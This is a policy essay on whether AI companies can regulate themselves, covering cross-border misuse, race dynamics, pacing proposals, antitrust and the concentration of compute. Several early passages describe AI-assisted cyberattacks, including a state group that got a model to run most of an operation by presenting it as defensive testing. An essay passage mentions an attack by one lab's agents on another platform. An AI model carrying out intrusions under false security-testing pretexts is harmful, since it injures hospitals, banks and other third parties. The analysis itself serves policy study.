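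### How one attack can involve several countries

A lawsuit is harder still when the victim is abroad. For example, a company in one country might publish a model's weights, a hobbyist in a second might remove the safeguards and post the result, and a criminal might use it against a hospital in a third. The hospital would have to identify the criminal, who may be out of reach of its courts. The hobbyist probably has no money. The company does, but it has no connection with the hospital and could argue that the hobbyist and the criminal made the decisions that led to the harm.

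Attacks on South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 came close to this pattern. The attacker used ARTEX, a free program built in China for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the user gives it a target and a goal, and it connects to models such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, which divide up the work of scanning, finding weaknesses and exploiting them.

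The security company CrowdStrike said the Korean attacks combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code, so the attacker used a Chinese tool and an American model against victims in a third country. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* reports that at least nine institutions were hit or targeted from late September. CrowdStrike thought the likely attacker was a 26-year-old man in Guangdong with fairly limited technical skills. He reportedly denied it and said somebody had stolen his identity.

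ARTEX's developer took the original down in October because of the misuse, but copies had already spread. The FBI found that people could still get it from archives, altered versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. In November the security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, including 1,608 that were open to the public internet at the time. ARTEX is a program rather than a model, but withdrawing a model's weights after release would fail for the same reason, because copies would remain available.

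A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer in any country without a treaty or court order. Anthropic did this in 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing, and used it against about 30 targets around the world. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, but this was only a partial success for self-regulation because the attackers had already got past the safeguards. No company could have cut the attackers off if they had been running an open-weight model on their own machines.

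### The attacks of autumn 2026

The Korean case was one of many. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the NCSC found that attackers had combined automated testing tools with cheap, capable open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action.

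Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. The figure counts all breaches through unauthorised access, not only the many thought to involve AI.

The FBI has published two warnings. On 13 November it said that various groups had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and gained access to more than 2,250 organisations by compromising a cloud backup service those organisations depended on. It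 also reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to controlling a privileged account in under three hours.

The second warning, on 5 December, described AI-assisted hacking campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that American officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China of several recent break-ins, including one into an unclassified CIA system. The US government has not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

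According to the NCSC, the attackers used common tools and exploited no new vulnerabilities, but AI let them work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the tools mostly looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried weak passwords, so a fault that might have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes. In its annual report, summarised in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the NCSC likewise expects AI to expand existing methods more than to find new kinds of weakness.

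It is hard to say how much of the total harm is due to AI. The annual report counts attacks of every kind and covers the year to August 2026, just before the rise. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026), the report lists 1,831 reported attacks, of which 337 needed the NCSC's support and 80 were nationally significant. No comparable count exists yet for the autumn.

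The attacks are good evidence that AI can harm people who had no part in building or buying it, but weaker evidence that developers caused the harm by taking too little care. Many victims had left obvious gaps in their own defences, and a strong password costs less than redesigning a model. Trout reports that research on AI liability usually finds developers best placed to prevent harm cheaply, and more so as models act with less supervision. That seems doubtful for these attacks. It would be more convincing if a model found entirely new weaknesses, because victims can do little about a fault that nobody knows exists.

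Attackers could also choose between models. In the ARTEX installations that the FBI studied, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common, because they were capable, cheap and showed no sign of refusing work presented as security testing. If one company tightens its safeguards, some attackers will switch to another company's model.

### Why partial membership is weak

A voluntary code protects people only to the extent that developers join it, because attackers can switch to models from developers that haven't. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance every year of releasing something dangerous. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one dangerous release. If five of them join a code and each cuts its own risk to 1%, an 80% reduction, the overall risk falls by only about a third, to 26%.

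| Yearly risk for each developer | Chance of at least one dangerous release |
|---|---|
| All ten at 5% | 40% |
| Five at 1%, five at 5% | 26% |
| Five at zero, five at 5% | 23% |
| All ten at 1% | 10% |

The five members could make themselves perfectly safe and still leave the public with more than half the original risk. It would be better for all ten to reach 1%.

The calculation assumes that the developers' risks are independent, meaning that one company's mistake does not change the chance that another will make one. This is unlikely to be strictly true, because companies copy one another's methods and rely on similar tests. If a flawed test misled all ten at once, dangerous releases would come in clusters, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be below 40%. Partial membership would still be inadequate. In the extreme case where the ten always fail together, the yearly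 risk is 5%, and it stays at 5% however careful five of them become, as long as the other five do not change.

A better objection is that some developers are more dangerous than others. Companies at the frontier can release capabilities that nobody else has. Suppose the five members began with a risk of 8% each and the five outsiders with 2%. The overall risk is again about 40%, but it falls to 14% when the members cut theirs to 1%. A code that covers the most capable developers can therefore reduce the risk a great deal even if it covers only half the industry. The benefit may not last, because the best open-weight models are only months behind. A code among the leaders would then mostly delay the harm, which is still valuable if defenders use the time.

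### When every company means well

The problem can arise even when no company is careless, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in 2016. Trout applies their idea, the unilateralist's curse, to AI. When several people can each take an action on their own, and each has imperfect knowledge, the action will happen if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will mistake a harmful action for a good one, even if they all want what is best for everyone.

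Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of ten well-meaning companies has a 90% chance of realising this. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one company gets it wrong and publishes. If the ten had to decide by majority vote, they would publish about once in 7,000 times. The companies' judgment is equally good in both cases, but when each can publish on its own, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

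Trout imagines an idealistic founder who is sure they have solved the problem of controlling superhuman AI and dismisses the few outsiders who can see what is happening. A higher ethical standard would not stop this founder, who already believes that the release will benefit humanity. Larger damages would not help either if the founder thinks the chance of paying them is close to zero. An obligation to consult others and take their doubts seriously might help. Trout suggests that a mutual insurer might provide this, because its policyholders elect the board, so AI companies that all joined one would have some say over each other's conduct.

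Majority voting has its own drawbacks. If most companies were too timid, they could block a release that would have done a lot of good. Shared tests could also mislead the majority, which would make a vote much less reliable than calculated. And rivals who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. These objections matter less when a release is irreversible and a company that waits can still publish later.

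### Who stands outside the pledges

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Some of the leading developers have since entered joint agreements, but no agreement includes all of them.

The White House Accord has only American signatories, so it leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, the Chinese companies behind many of the most capable open-weight models. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious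 incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

A company can be careful without joining a pledge, as Z.AI was when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Extensive safeguards also do not always prevent misuse, and an Anthropic model was used in an attack in South Korea despite them. But a pledge that omits DeepSeek does not cover the models that the FBI found attackers using most. It also does nothing about people like ARTEX's developer, who needed only an account on a code-sharing site.

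### Would national law do any better?

Much of this argument counts against national law as well as voluntary codes. If the United States licensed every American developer, the five outsiders in the example could be developers in other countries, and the yearly risk would still be 26%. Governments also have some of the same incentives as companies, since a country that restrains its developers bears the burden alone while people everywhere share the benefit. Dasdan (2025) argues in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that coordination over AI is harder than it was over nuclear weapons, partly because military and commercial motives push in the same direction.

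However, a large market gives its government some power over foreign companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, one criterion for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk is its market reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer's nationality makes no difference, so a foreign company that wants European customers has to comply, and it may find it simpler to apply the same rules everywhere. This power is weaker over someone who gives software away, because they have no European sales to lose.

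National law can also compel companies that would never volunteer, including Google and Meta if they stayed outside every pledge. Borders weaken both laws and voluntary codes because some companies are beyond a government's reach, but they weaken codes more because companies within that reach can also decline to join.

The best reply in defense of self-regulation is that companies also suffer from one another's disasters. Trout says the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the whole nuclear industry and strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. American nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by policing one another. AI companies could have a similar reason to put pressure on a careless rival, and they could do so across borders more easily than a regulator could.

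But a shared reputation, like other things companies share, benefits each company whether or not it helps to protect it, so a company can cut corners and leave its competitors to bear most of the damage. Trout sees the beginnings of mutual policing in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has a very long way to go. The incentive to police one another also depends on a disaster that the public notices and blames on AI. Thousands of small break-ins through weak passwords may cost a great deal in total without giving any AI company much reason to discipline another.

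## Can rival companies keep safety promises that cost them ground?

A company that holds back a model to test it loses sales, and the public gains little if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime. The company therefore has less reason to delay an irreversible step when a competitor will take it anyway. Competition also gives the company more reason to neglect harm to outsiders, because rivals can overtake it while it works to prevent that harm.

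### The cost of waiting alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 20. Each can spend another six months testing its new model or rush it out now. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it gets 16 and its rival gets 4. Each rushed release also lowers each company's payoff by 4 on average, because an accident could turn the public and lawmakers against the whole industry. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

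| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each earn 2 more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had waited. Neither gains ground, since they still split the market equally. If A waits alone, it loses most of its customers and still suffers the damage from B's release.

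Each company would gain from a safety promise that also bound its rival, but not from one that bound only itself. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping a guarantee about new models. It saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

### A model of the race

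*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

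A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting safety gains them little. If μ is close to zero, risk-taking decides the race, and every team gives up safety entirely.

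In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or never starts if that figure is 1 or more.

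Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when all teams know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
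| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

More teams generally mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 5 and hostility is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

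Lower hostility reduces the danger in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge.

Their most surprising result is that the danger increases when teams know each other's skill. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety Δ lower. It would then succeed with probability *s* − Δ, whereas staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the hostility between the teams. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to lower its own safety to Δ/*e*. With full hostility (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

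Total ignorance is always the safest of the three cases. When skill matters little and hostility is low, teams may be safer knowing everyone's skill than knowing only their own. For example, with two teams and both μ and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if each team knows both teams' skill and 78% if each knows only its own.

Concentration of the industry in a few companies, which critics usually count against self-regulation, can therefore make restraint easier. Openness about capabilities can make it harder, because a company that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. However, the teams in the model cannot prove that they are being careful or make a binding agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can destroy the trust an agreement would need.

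The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and certain disaster if that winner takes no precautions. Real competition may have no end point. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also point out that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first, since they can learn from its research and mistakes. A smaller advantage from being first gives a company less reason to neglect safety.

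### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat safety as a cooperation problem. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and it can still compete on everything else. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss for cooperating alone, a small gain for exploiting a cooperative rival, and a large loss if nobody cooperates.

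In the example of A and B, trusting the other company to wait makes no difference, because rushing is better whatever the other does. But suppose a company that rushes while its rival waits looks reckless by comparison, and this lowers its payoff from 12 to 9. Each company then prefers to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from waiting and 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so A should wait if *p* is above two-thirds. If the payoff for waiting while the other rushes also rose from 0 to 1, *p* would only have to exceed one-half.

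Evidence of a company's caution can therefore make its rivals more cautious, which gives the company more reason to stay cautious itself. Trust can also collapse through the same feedback. This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found, because they studied what teams know about one another's skill, not their conduct. Ideally, a company would show rivals how carefully it works without revealing how close they are to catching up, but the same test results often reveal both.

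Repeated dealings also help, since a company that breaks an understanding can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn that this incentive weakens if AI advances so fast that one company could gain an overwhelming lead, because retaliation would come too late.

They also ask why drug companies, which profit greatly from getting to market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

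### Do customers, investors and insurers reward safety?

Some defenders of self-regulation expect market pressure to discourage carelessness in AI as well. In theory, customers pay less for a dangerous product, and an accident damages the seller's reputation. Askell and colleagues accept this reasoning but think the pressure is weak in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but the first serious accident might be irreversible. And as Trout argued, market pressure does little to protect third parties anyway.

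The best evidence that rival companies can keep such promises is Anthropic's commercial success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that Anthropic set out to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer could prosper. Even a critic, Karpf, describes Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. But customers may have chosen its models because they were capable, so its success shows that a company with a reputation for caution can grow, but not that caution caused the growth.

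The evidence from investors is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's trillion-dollar stock-market listing came two months after Amodei called for slower development. Either investors did not mind a slowdown or they did not expect much of one. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". That suggests safety problems can delay a company's stock-market listing, though Altman did not say that investors had demanded better safeguards.

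Insurers have a mixed record in cybersecurity, the nearest comparable field. Thomas reports that they failed for decades to make their customers more secure but have succeeded in the past several years, mostly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. Thomas concludes that insurance can reduce the worst practices, but that frontier AI needs somebody to identify and enforce the best ones.

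Employees may be putting more pressure on companies than any of these groups. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, resigned within weeks of each other in 2026 and criticised how companies were handling safety. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for a more deliberate pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). A company that depends on scarce researchers cannot easily ignore them. But the petition asked the US government for help, so the signatories apparently did not expect their employers to slow down on their own.

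### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei published the essay on 12 September. It argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a warning to every developer. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
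- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

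Companies can publicly agree in this way without committing themselves to anything. In the example, A and B both prefer that both wait, and they could truthfully say so while preparing to rush. Their statements would help only by making each more confident about what the other will do.

Companies will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage without a binding agreement, contrary to the simplest version of the payoff table. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But these delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

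Governments were less receptive at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to protect American dominance.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the leading company. That company has an interest in a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current position, so companies that are behind have reason to be suspicious, even if Amodei is sincere.

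### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. At the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. They wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

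A limit needs a common measure, and they suggested perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that was always choosing between four equally likely continuations would have a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower score. Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. Pachocki argues that loss has tracked a huge range of abilities, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics.

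Pachocki also acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge leads close rivals to take more risks. Publishing the figures makes sense as part of an agreement, because companies cannot keep to a shared limit without a way to measure it. If no agreement follows, publication may intensify the race.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving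 well.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index, in which higher scores are better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. He warned too that a limit on the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes companies hard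 to compare.

Limits on computing power also have problems. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the US order of 2023. Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These checks would be harder to game than a single number. But companies could more easily dispute whether one of them had crossed the line, and A would find it harder to be sure that B was waiting.

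### What antitrust law allows

Even if rivals found a good measure, an agreement to stop at a certain level might be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Askell and colleagues explain the law's purpose using the example of a price war. The companies would all earn more if they agreed to stop, much like A and B, but the law forbids this because customers benefit from the low prices. A race to neglect safety has a similar structure, except that it harms the public.

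Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because it assumed that competition itself was harmful.

The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. If they warn one another about a newly discovered attack or develop a common safety test, they can still compete on the speed, price and quality of their models. If they agree not to train a model beyond a certain capability, they restrict what they can sell, which looks much more like a cartel. Checking such a limit might also require them to exchange plans for future products. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the main legal constraint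 on private governance of AI and recommends that companies carefully limit the information they share.

Amodei conceded in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would have each lab adopt common limits individually. That is probably safer legally, since the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. But a company can abandon an individual promise as soon as a rival pulls ahead, so this approach loses much of what makes an agreement useful.

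Legislators could remove the antitrust obstacle. Thomas notes that the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers can set common standards for rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress gave it a legal role. Critics suspect the AI companies' motives for seeking similar protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that coordinated pacing would burden newcomers with rules that only rich, established companies could afford. Thomas thinks compliance costs are a minor barrier when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

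The cartel objection concerns more than the cost of compliance, because a limit can also protect the leading companies directly. Limiting how fast every company may improve its models keeps the leaders ahead, whereas requiring every company to stop at the same level of capability lets the others catch up while the leaders work on their safeguards. A fixed limit of the kind Altman and Brockman proposed is therefore less likely to entrench the leaders than a limit on speed, provided that smaller companies can afford the safeguards needed to pass it.

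## What does concentrated control of compute, data and talent do to outside checks?

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so any limit on those models, voluntary or legal, would bind only a handful of firms. Critics think this concentration weakens self-regulation, because the customers, researchers and governments who might hold these companies to their promises also depend on the companies. Others reply that a handful of companies is easier to watch than thousands.

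### Who controls the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run enormous data centres for their own use, for paying customers or both. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

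The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where those developers get their compute.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 (90% range) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
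| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

These five do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI thinks their share may grow much larger within a few years. They also do business with one another. Google supplies its competitor Anthropic, and SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both.

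In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third with 824. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, and Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% as much, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026).

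Even fewer companies make the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips and prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. China is trying to build its own supply, but ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships.

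### Data and talent

Data is harder to monopolise than chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that data is easy to copy and that one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to others. Much of the text that developers train on comes from the public internet. A company's exclusive data is mainly the material it pays people to write or grade, and its users' conversations. OpenAI has around a billion users. Competitors can get some of the value of this data indirectly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

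Outsiders cannot tell how concentrated this private data is, because developers seldom disclose what they train on. Even companies that release their models' weights withhold this information. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of an open source model. For outside checks, this secrecy probably matters more than who owns the data, because a researcher who cannot see the training data cannot easily tell whether a model solved a test or was trained on the answers.

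The best-known figures on talent are several years old. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. These figures show a strong movement out of universities, but not how researchers are now divided among the leading companies.

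Skilled people can matter more than equipment. Sastry and colleagues mention that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Researchers can also resign and talk, as Coxon and Benton did when they left Anthropic. Concentrated talent therefore deprives outsiders of expertise, but it also lets many people who could raise an alarm see what is going on.

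### Why outsiders struggle to contest a safety claim

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that governments often have to rely on AI companies' reports about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. To check such a report, an outsider needs access to the model, enough compute to run it, and staff who know how to test it.

When CAISI had all three, its findings differed sharply from the developer's. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind American models. In May 2026 CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. It had chosen its tests in advance, including some non-public ones that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own setup. The disagreement was about ability, not safety, but a claim that a model is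 too weak to be dangerous depends on the same kind of measurement.

CAISI could do this because DeepSeek had published the weights. Two months later, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of hacking tests. Their overall score for it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They measured the full ability of the American closed models in the comparison by testing them with safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. If a company can decide how much an auditor sees, it partly controls what the auditor can test, even when the auditor is a government laboratory.

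How much compute an outsider needs depends on the claim being checked. A public body can afford to run a finished model through a set of tests. But if a company says that filtering its training data made a frontier model safer, repeating that experiment would require training two comparable models, one with the filter and one without. Isambard-AI, which became Britain's most powerful public supercomputer in 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly equivalent to the H100. OpenAI used about 320 times as much compute at the end of that year. The argument that outsiders lack the resources to check companies is therefore strong for claims about how a model was trained, but fairly weak for claims about what an open-weight model can do.

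### How companies can shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Concentration makes this easier. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little to lose. AI companies also employ many of the experts governments would want to consult.

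Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The interviews show which channels experts suspect, but not how often companies have changed laws through them.

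Individual cases are also hard to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. But smaller companies and some academics also opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and after it was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The leading companies do not always agree, which limits what they can achieve together.

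Advice from industry does not always serve industry. Sastry and colleagues' paper, five of whose 19 authors worked at OpenAI, sets out ways for governments to monitor and restrict companies like OpenAI. Still, a government that depends on companies for its expertise will struggle to tell when their advice is slanted.

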